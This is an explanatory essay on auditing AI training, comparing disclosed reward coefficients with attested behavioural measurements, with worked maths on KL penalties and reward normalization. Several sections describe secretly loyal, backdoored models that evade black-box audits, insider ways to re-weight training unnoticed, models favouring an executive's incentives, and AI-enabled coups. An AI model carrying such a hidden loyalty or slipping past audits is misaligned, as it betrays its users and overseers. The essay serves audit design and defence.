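# Disclosing reward coefficients versus attesting measured behaviour in audits of AI training

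## What would a developer declare, and what is the auditor trying to catch?

AI developers shape much of a language model's behaviour late in its training, largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, other software scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and length, and developers choose how much each one counts. Those choices affect how the finished model behaves when the qualities conflict, for instance when the most helpful answer is also risky.

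An auditor who suspects that someone has secretly altered a model's priorities can ask for the reward coefficients, the numbers the developer used to weight the scores in training. The auditor can also ask for measurements of how often the finished model refuses harmless requests, how often it complies with harmful ones, and whose interests its answers favour.

### From several scores to one

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences between answers and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimizes the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers also score answers with AI graders,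 which are general language models that apply a written rubric, and with simple programs that check whether code runs or whether an answer has the right format. Each of these scores is a reward component.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that accidentally made the model flatter its users. OpenAI writes that its reward signals assess whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published guidelines and liked by users. It adds that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behaviour that training produces.

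In the common case the developer adds the components up:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $R$ is the total reward that training tries to raise. Each $r_k$ is the score from one reward component, and $w_k$ is its reward coefficient, the number that multiplies the score before the scores are added. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. For a single answer, the training software can estimate it as the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability of giving that answer to the reference model's. The KL coefficient, $\beta$, sets how heavily the reward penalises that movement.

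The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that without the penalty, a model may exploit their flaws and produce nonsense that scores well. But $\beta$ also affects priorities. Doubling every $w_k$ has exactly the same effect on the best attainable model as halving $\beta$, so a list of coefficients that leaves out $\beta$ is incomplete.

In a made-up case, a user asks what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous. A full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety; a guarded answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With both coefficients at 1, the guarded answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2. If someone cuts the safety coefficient to 0.5, the full answer wins by 1.05 to 0.95, as it does at any safety coefficient below two-thirds. Training then favours the full answer, even though the reward models, the prompts and the written policy are the same as before.

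*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, calls it common practice to encode priorities in such weights. Google used a weighted sum of helpfulness, factuality and safety scores for its first Gemini models, according to a passage of its technical report that HackerNoon reprinted. But for GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports. An answer with a safety score of zero then earns nothing, however helpful it is, and that part of the reward has no coefficients to declare.

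Other designs have too many weights to declare easily. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a separate set of criterion weights for every training question, so a full declaration would need one list per question. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared question-by-question weights with one fixed list. The two performed about equally well, and the fixed list became the default because it was simpler and easier to reproduce. This is mildly good news for auditors because, at least in that setting, a developer could commit to a short list with very little loss in performance.

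### Two specimens

A declaration of coefficients might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model, version 7 | 1.0 |
| Safety grader, version 3 | 0.8 |
| Factual accuracy grader, version 3 | 0.6 |
| Length penalty, per 1,000 words | −0.2 |
| KL coefficient β, against the fine-tuned checkpoint | 0.02 |

The alternative is a list of operating points. An operating point is the measured position of a trained model on two or more competing behaviours. Yuan and colleagues offer a usable pattern. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sorted them by apparent intent and drew four answers to each. They graded every answer as safe or unsafe, and then graded the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. A declaration on that pattern, again with invented figures and with refusals added:

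| Kind of request | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.3% | 2% | 3.6 |
| Dual-use (legitimate or harmful, depending on detail) | 5% | 14% | 3.1 |
| Malicious | 3% | 91% | 1.8 |

A fuller version, called a trade-off profile, would repeat these rows for many topics, users and situations, including questions in which particular politicians or companies have a stake. Nobody can work out the second table from the first, because the effect of a coefficient of 0.8 depends partly on the scale of the score it multiplies.

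A developer can give the auditor either table as a disclosure or as an attestation. A disclosure is the developer's own statement of a fact about training, made to the public or to an auditor in confidence. For example, OpenAI disclosed that a new signal in its flattering update weakened an older one, but it gave no figures, so readers have to take the company's word. An attestation is a signed statement backed by evidence that another party can check.

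For coefficients, that evidence might be a training log that nobody can edit afterwards and proof that the logged run produced the model now in service. For operating points, it might be an outside laboratory's results on a held-out evaluation (a test whose items the developer has never seen) and proof that the laboratory tested the model that customers get. A signature alone makes it easier to punish a false statement but doesn't help anyone detect one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, recommend tamper-proof logs and signed copies of model weights as ordinary security measures. Both would also supply some of the evidence that an attestation needs.

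### Covert re-prioritization

The auditor is trying to catch covert re-prioritization, which is an undeclared change in training that alters which goals, values or people a model favours. Examples include a product team quietly halving a safety coefficient to please users and an engineer training a model to protect one politician. A change the developer announces does not count, however unwelcome it is.

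The most serious version is a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, and give a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice of the paper, describes two ways such loyalties vary. They differ in how broadly they activate, from a single trigger phrase to a constant watch for opportunities, and in how freely the model chooses what to do.

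Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers but give unusual attention to insiders. Junior engineers handle the training data and model weights, and they attract less notice than executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. Executives are a problem for any audit that relies on disclosure, because the person who approves the company's statement may be the person who ordered the change.

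The stakes depend on how much work these models may end up doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, treat secret loyalties as one of three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The other two are an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leaders, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A leader who re-weights a model changes every copy of it and needs only the few people who ran the training to go along and keep quiet, rather than the many it would take to misuse an organization of people.

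### Deliberate changes and accidents

Favouritism in a deployed model does not prove that somebody planted it. Kwon and colleagues report that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the individual was Musk. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt. Asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". The wording of the question mattered a good deal, because when Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and produced a long comparison.

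Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation and rewrote the prompt; it also promised a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This explanation seems the most likely, which makes Grok 4 a good example of a hidden preference for one person in a working product, though probably not one that xAI put there deliberately.

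Two earlier Grok incidents did involve somebody's decision. In February 2025 the chatbot briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). In May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an employee's unauthorized change (Newsday, 2025) and conceded that the change had bypassed its code review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). Both changes were to instructions, not training, so they fall just outside the definition, but they show that one employee can get past a company's checks and redirect a public chatbot on a political subject.

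Accidental favouritism may also be common. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) ran 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models, working for a fictional company, were asked to recommend investments that cost money now and pay off later. The models' advice shifted towards the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, though nobody had told them to serve those incentives. An auditor who finds that a model favours its boss therefore needs to compare it with the same model before the suspected change or with other companies' models. Even a clear difference shows only that something changed, so the auditor has to check the training records to learn whether anyone intended the change.

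### Why ask for one and not the other

The argument for disclosing coefficients starts with the fact that they are what the developer adjusts to change the model's behaviour. If a developer declared 0.8 last quarter and the log now shows 0.4, the auditor can find the change by comparing the two numbers. The comparison has no sampling error, and the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which topic the change would affect. A model that recognizes a test and behaves well during it cannot alter the log. The record is also evidence about intent, since a configuration file usually has an author and a date. A regulator can also punish a false coefficient more easily than a refusal rate that came out a few points off, because the false coefficient is clearly a false statement.

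The advantage of measuring behaviour is that it covers every route to the same result. An insider can retrain the safety grader, change the examples the model learns from, or edit the system prompt without touching the coefficients, and the first table will still be accurate. Grok 4 is close to a real-world example of this problem, because anyone could read its instructions but they did not explain what it did. Coefficients can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easy one whatever the weights. Operating points work just as well for OpenAI's multiplied scores as for a weighted sum, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat the measurements. These measurements may be enough to catch broad changes. Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political slant straightforward to detect,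 for example, because an evaluator need only keep asking about politics.

No published study appears to have compared the two approaches directly, by secretly altering a model's reward coefficients and giving one audit team the coefficients and another the behavioural results. Any comparison has to draw on research done for other purposes: experiments in training on several rewards, developers' accounts of their own mistakes, exercises in which auditors look for planted flaws, and cryptographic work on proving test results.

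The closest thing to a contest is Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained open-weight models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never elsewhere. Auditors who could only converse with the models or prompt them, using five standard techniques, detected nothing when they did not know the politician's name. When they knew it, the best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out poisoned conversations even when these made up about 3% of the total, though with more false alarms than at higher concentrations.

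That result clearly supports looking inside the training process, but it doesn't support disclosing coefficients. Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty with example conversations, so there were no reward components to re-weight, and an honest list of coefficients would not have helped the auditor. The only number in their set-up that resembles an entry in the first table is the strength of a KL penalty, which they used to keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original's.

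## What does a reward coefficient mean without its scale?

The effect of a safety coefficient of 0.8 depends on the scale of the safety grader's scores, the strength of the KL penalty and any rescaling the training software does before it updates the model. A short derivation gives the exact relationship for the standard training objective.

### The model that training aims for

Take a single prompt. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's probability of giving it, and $s(y)=\sum_k w_k r_k(y)$ for the answer's weighted score. Averaged over all possible answers, the total reward from the previous section is then

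$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[s(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the maximization needs a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for handling a constraint. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, sets out the steps. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

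$$s(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer. The logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ must therefore equal $s(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best attainable model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the weighted score divided by $\beta$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as updating beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula holds whether the scores come from a model of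 human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar formula with several weighted objectives inside the exponential.

Each coefficient appears in the formula only as part of the product $w_k r_k/\beta$. If someone multiplies a component's scores by $a$ and divides its coefficient by $a$, the model stays the same. For fixed scores, only the ratios $w_k/\beta$ matter, so doubling every coefficient has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that only the proportions between the weights matter in any weighted sum, too.

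Adding a constant to a component also has no effect, because $Z$ absorbs it. A component therefore affects the model only through differences in its scores between answers to the same prompt. A grader that gives every answer to a prompt the same score has no effect for that prompt, however large its coefficient.

### One request, two answers

Suppose a user makes a borderline request and the model can either comply or refuse. The reference model complies half the time. Complying scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm; refusing scores 0 for both. The helpfulness coefficient is 1 throughout, and the training software subtracts harm after multiplying it by a harm weight $w$. The formula then reduces to

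$$\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})}=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{2-w}{\beta}\right)$$

With $w$ and $\beta$ both at 1, the odds are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model complies 73% of the time. The other rows change one or two things at a time.

| Change | Declared harm weight | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% |
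| Harm model's output tripled | 1 | 27% |
| Output tripled, weight cut to a third | 1/3 | 73% |
| β halved | 1 | 88% |
| Reference model complies 10% of the time | 1 | 23% |

Four of the five rows have the same declared harm weight, yet compliance in those rows ranges from 23% to 88%. In the fifth row, the developer switches to a harm model whose scores are three times as large and cuts the weight to match. This doesn't change the model's priorities, but an auditor comparing coefficients would see a two-thirds cut in the weight on harm and raise a false alarm.

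An insider could raise compliance from 73% to 84% by swapping in a harm model whose scores are a third of the size, while leaving the weight at 1.

These percentages describe the optimum, which real training only approaches. One network has to handle every prompt at once, and developers usually stop training long before the probabilities settle. The direction of each effect should carry over to real training, but the exact percentages won't.

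### What normalization does to the numbers

Many developers train with an algorithm that rescales the rewards, which changes what the declared coefficients mean. A widely used example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model. For each prompt, the software samples a group of answers, perhaps eight. It scores each answer on every component and adds up the weighted scores. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average total from the answer's total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, while a KL penalty keeps the model near the reference.

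Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation removes its scale. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for large groups this is equivalent to replacing the KL coefficient $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward across the model's answers. As the model settles on one kind of answer, $\sigma$ falls, so the KL penalty weakens during training even though the declared coefficient stays the same. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, likewise find that the standardized reward replaces the raw reward in the formula for the optimum.

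In the comply-or-refuse example, there are only two possible answers, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores and leaves only which one scored higher. Complying scores higher whenever the harm weight is below 2. With $\beta$ at 1, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for large groups gives a compliance rate of 85% at any harm weight below 2 and 15% at any weight above it. Cutting the weight from 2.1 to 1.9 would therefore raise compliance on this prompt from 15% to 85%, while cutting it from 1.9 to 0.1 would change nothing. Real prompts have many possible answers, so the switch is rarely this sharp.

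The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the form of the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty, which its designers meant as an estimate of the ordinary KL divergence, in effect behaves like the reverse divergence, with the two models swapped. With the ordinary divergence and large groups, a small enough $\beta$ pushes the model to give the higher-scoring answer every time. A $\beta$ of 1 is small enough here, so the 85% becomes 100%.

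GRPO removes the scale of the total reward but preserves the relative scales of its components. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals that component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. They simulated two rewards with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. By their formula, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on the advantage.

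This gives a usable measure of effective weight, the influence a component really has on training. For uncorrelated components under GRPO, it is

$$\frac{|w_k|\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the component's scores among answers to the same prompt. Correlated components complicate matters, because each one picks up influence from the others. If the helpfulness model already dislikes dangerous answers, training will discourage them somewhat even with the safety coefficient at zero.

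Ichihara and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, adding an accuracy score and a readability score with equal weights. Under GRPO the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. Normalizing each score separately raised that to 69%. Anyone who read only the coefficients would have concluded that accuracy and readability counted equally in both runs.

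Other groups have found the same problem. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) combined a score between 0 and 1 with a confidence score on a different scale. When they added the two before normalizing, the confidence score dominated the training updates by roughly a factor of ten. *APEX* (2026) reports the same effect in image generators with equal preset weights and calls it "variance hijacking".

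Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each reward component within the group before applying the weights. Their simplest example has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so GRPO assigns advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the better answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO therefore gives no extra credit for passing the second test. Under GDPO, each test that only the better answer passes adds 0.7071 to its advantage, so it gets 0.7071 in the first case and 1.4142 in the second. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch to keep their overall size steady.

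Because GDPO removes each component's scale before applying the weights, tripling the harm model's output has no effect. A declared coefficient is much closer to an effective weight under GDPO than under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues found that models can still respond weakly to a change in it.

But normalization removes the size of the harm along with the scale. In the comply-or-refuse example, complying scores better than refusing on helpfulness and worse on harm, and normalization makes the two differences equally large. With equal coefficients they cancel, and the model keeps complying half the time. It would do the same if complying scored 100 for harm. So coefficients of 1 and 1 lead to 73% compliance under the plain objective, 85% under GRPO and 50% under GDPO.

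Some developers build the rescaling into the coefficients. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) set each weight to 1 divided by its score's standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training data. They then doubled the weight on covering the right topics and scaled the weights to add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the topic score had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the length score 0.2. The final weights would be 0.89 and 0.11, a ratio of eight to one, even though the intended emphasis was two to one. A reader would need the measured standard deviations to recover the intended ratio.

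### The coefficient as an exchange rate

Once the scales are known, a pair of coefficients has a natural reading as a price. Suppose training has reached a point on the Pareto frontier between average helpfulness $H$ and average harm $M$, and consider a tiny move along the frontier that adds $dM$ of harm and $dH$ of helpfulness. If the move raised the weighted total, or if its reverse did, the original point would not have been optimal. At a smooth point the gain and the loss must therefore balance:

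$$w_H\,dH=w_M\,dM,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{dH}{dM}=\frac{w_M}{w_H}$$

The ratio of the coefficients is the slope of the frontier at the chosen point. With both at 1, training stops where one more point of harm would add one more point of helpfulness. With a KL penalty, the same is true among models equally far from the reference model. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes this geometrically: the weights fix the slope of a straight line, and the optimum is where that line touches the frontier.

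Harm weights and outcomes match one-to-one only if the frontier curves smoothly, and frontiers often don't. We can see this by leaving out the KL penalty and giving the model a third option, a partial answer that scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harm. Moving from refusal to the partial answer gains 7.5 points of helpfulness per point of harm, while moving on to full compliance gains only 0.625. At any harm weight between 0.625 and 7.5, the best model gives the partial answer every time. The frontier has a kink there, so the coefficient could change nearly twelvefold without affecting behaviour. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that in a broad class of decision problems the frontier lies on a many-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomize, so we should expect kinks.

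Without the partial answer, the frontier is a straight line from refusal to compliance, with two points of helpfulness for every point of harm. Any harm weight below 2 gives a model that always complies, and any weight above 2 gives one that always refuses. At exactly 2, every compliance rate is equally good, so the coefficient doesn't determine which one the developer gets. Klemenc and Scagliotti use a straight frontier like this as an example, and they prove that ties between different outcomes are rare. With two objectives, at most a countable set of weight ratios allows them. In theory, then, a fully specified set of weights nearly always leads to one outcome. Recovering the weights from behaviour is harder because many sets of weights can lead to the same outcome.

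Some outcomes can't be reached with any fixed weights. Suppose the partial answer is worse, scoring 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm. It beats refusal only if the harm weight is below 1.6 and beats compliance only if the weight is above 2.4, so no weight makes it beat both, even though it is more helpful than refusing and less harmful than complying. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found that on an inward-curving frontier like this, changing the weights made the solution jump from one end to the other.

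How much this matters for language models is less clear, because they choose their answers at random. A model that complies half the time and refuses the other half averages 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm, which beats the poor partial answer. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that fixed weights can find every policy on the frontier when randomized policies are allowed. But that result assumes a policy can give each answer any probability. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), from researchers at Amazon, argues that the relationship between a network's parameters and its scores is so irregular that no fixed set of reward weights finds the best trade-offs. A developer may also prefer a model that always gives a mediocre partial answer to one that fully complies half the time and refuses the other half, and would then need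 something other than a weighted sum.

The KL penalty smooths all this out. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with the penalty included in each objective, every weight gives a unique model and together the weights reach the whole frontier. But the smoothing can be slight. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the reference model is equally likely to give each answer. In the example with the good partial answer, raising the harm weight from 1 to 5 only moves the share of partial answers from 99.8% to just under 100%. With only compliance and refusal available, raising the weight from 1.9 to 2.1 reduces compliance from 88% to 12%.

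Jiang and colleagues derive how fast a model's behaviour changes with the weight for a single prompt. The rate rises as $\beta$ falls, and it is proportional to the variance, across the model's own answers, of the difference between the two reward scores. A change in coefficient therefore has the most effect where the model still gives a mix of answers that the two scorers rate differently. They also trained summarizers from a small Qwen model on a quality score and a faithfulness score, with $\beta$ at 0.05 and evenly spaced weights. The largest gap between neighbouring models was about six times the smallest. The measurements were noisy, since each used only 64 prompts. Even so, an auditor who allowed coefficients a 10% tolerance band would not know how much change in behaviour that permitted.

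### A published rule: Llama 2

Developers rarely publish their reward rules in enough detail to test any of this, but Meta did for its Llama 2 chat models. Its rule shows how much a list of coefficients can miss. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, with no coefficient balancing them. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. If a prompt was tagged, or if the safety model scored the answer below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score.

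The priority given to safety therefore depended on the tags and the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers the filter flagged at a threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, and it caught 55% of the unsafe answers. If training was similar to the test set, nearly half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts were rewarded for helpfulness alone. Moving the threshold to 0.05 or dropping some tags would have changed the model's priorities without changing any coefficient.

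Meta then undid the squashing function that had confined the chosen score to the range from 0 to 1, and standardized the result's average and spread (a step known as whitening). It did this partly to balance the reward against the KL penalty, whose coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. By the formula for the optimum, halving $\beta$ doubled the reward's weight relative to the penalty in the larger models. With a standardized reward and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the same formula multiplies the relative odds of an answer one standard deviation better than another by $e^{100}$. No training run comes close to that, so the final behaviour must have depended heavily on when Meta stopped training.

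### What has to accompany the number

A developer might train with GRPO and declare coefficients of 1.0 for helpfulness, 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for factual accuracy. The helpfulness model's scores are unbounded, while the safety and accuracy graders score from 0 to 1. The spreads below are invented, and the last column assumes that the components are uncorrelated.

| Component | Declared coefficient | Spread among answers to one prompt | Effective weight |
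|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
| Safety | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.080 |

Safety looks almost as important as helpfulness in the declaration and has about a twentieth of the influence in training. It also ranks below accuracy, despite the larger coefficient. To work this out, and to notice if it changes, an auditor would need these facts alongside the coefficients:

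- The full reward rule, including thresholds and prompt tags, and the order in which the software weights, normalizes and adds the scores.
- The exact version of every reward model and grader, with a digital fingerprint of the file, since a replacement can have a different scale under the same name.
- The KL coefficient, the form of the penalty and the identity of the reference model.
- The spread of each component among answers to the same prompt, and its correlations with the others, logged throughout training. An average over all prompts isn't enough, because a safety grader may find no differences on the harmless majority of prompts and large ones on the few that matter.
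- The mix of training prompts, which decides how often each component gets a say.
- The length of the run and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint, because a model that stops early stays closer to the reference than the formula predicts.

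## When do coefficients fail to show a model's priorities?

An auditor with everything on that list could work out how strongly each reward component influenced a model during training, but not necessarily what priorities the model ended up with. In some experiments, halving a coefficient barely changed the model's behaviour, and in others, raising one reduced the behaviour it was supposed to encourage. AI companies have also found mistakes in their own training that let the scoring software read text it was not meant to see, and a list of coefficients would not have revealed any of these mistakes.

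A coefficient change that doesn't affect behaviour gives an auditor a false alarm. The companies' mistakes are more worrying because someone could deliberately make the same kind of change without making any declared number inaccurate.

### Cutting a weight to a quarter

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether behaviour follows a coefficient. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition maths problems with two rewards. A correct final answer earned one point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) earned another. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained separate models with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, using both GRPO and their own method, GDPO. They then repeated the experiment, giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct.

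The table gives the share of responses that ran over the limit on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths contest. Before this training, the share was 85.6%.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length paid only if correct | GDPO, length paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

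Under GRPO, the original rule, halving the length weight had almost no effect on how many responses exceeded the length limit. The AIME has 30 questions and each model answered every question 16 times, so the GRPO figures in the top three rows come to about 10, 12 and 11 long responses out of 480. The number rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and the model still stayed within the limit about 95% of the time. Accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight fell, as one would expect, but 30 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

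GRPO's arithmetic is part of the explanation. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, two short and two long, and all four are wrong. The correctness scores are all zero, so the totals differ only because of length. At a length weight of 1 the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0; at 0.25 they are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the weight, so the short attempts get an advantage of 0.87 in both cases. The same thing happens when all four attempts are correct. The weight matters only when some attempts are right and others wrong, and then any weight below 1 puts a long correct answer ahead of a short wrong one.

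GDPO applies the weights after normalizing, so they don't cancel in this way, but changing them barely affected behaviour there either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since writing less is much easier than solving competition problems. In a smaller model of the same family, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 of 500 training steps, while accuracy dipped. At any positive length weight, a short answer earns more reward than an equally good long one. A smaller weight may only mean that the model takes longer to learn to write short answers, and 500 steps were probably enough for that.

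Giving the length reward only to correct answers stopped short wrong answers from earning it. At a weight of 1.0, this raised the share of long responses under GRPO from 2.1% to 29.2%. Cutting the weight then had a visible effect, always in the expected direction. Liu and colleagues describe these models as more predictable, which is fair for GRPO. Under GDPO, the first cut raised the share from 12.3% to 31.9%, and the next two together added less than a percentage point. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the share rose steadily under both methods. Even with the better rule, an auditor could have predicted the direction of a cut's effect but not its size.

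Suppose a developer made two undeclared edits to the original GRPO recipe, halving the length weight in one run and adding the condition "if correct" to the reward code in another. An auditor who compared coefficients would flag the halved weight, which changes the result by 0.2 percentage points, but miss the new condition, which changes it by 27 points.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports a similar result. The Amazon team trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Doubling the accuracy weight from 0.25 to 0.5, and reducing the other two to compensate, raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 83.6%. Responses got slightly shorter, from 842 tokens to 831, even though brevity had less weight. In runs with different training settings, the same change made responses about 50 tokens longer and accuracy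 half a percentage point lower. These are averages over the best checkpoints of each run, so they are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that the weights had much control over the outcome.

### Raising a weight and getting less

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tried increasing weights instead. They trained models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowcharts in BPMN, a standard notation. Software scored each flowchart from 0 to 1 on its syntax (whether it obeyed the rules of the notation), its readability, and how well it matched a reference flowchart for the same description. The software used 38 measures, with no human or AI judges.

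The experiments used two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. Each model started either with or without prior training on example flowcharts. With six reward rules and two ways of generating the output, there were 48 configurations in total. Some rules weighted the three scores equally, while others gave one score 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. The results below are for models first trained on the examples. Each cell shows a score when all three were weighted equally, then when that score had 60% of the weight.

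| Score given 60% of the weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Match to the reference | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

The extra weight raised the score it targeted in one case out of six. The most dramatic result was Llama's on syntax, where the model settled into producing similar, rule-breaking flowcharts whatever the description. Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one score dominates and a model's attempts hardly differ on it, the comparison between attempts is mostly noise. They also note that all three scores depend on the same flowchart, so a change that raises one can lower the others.

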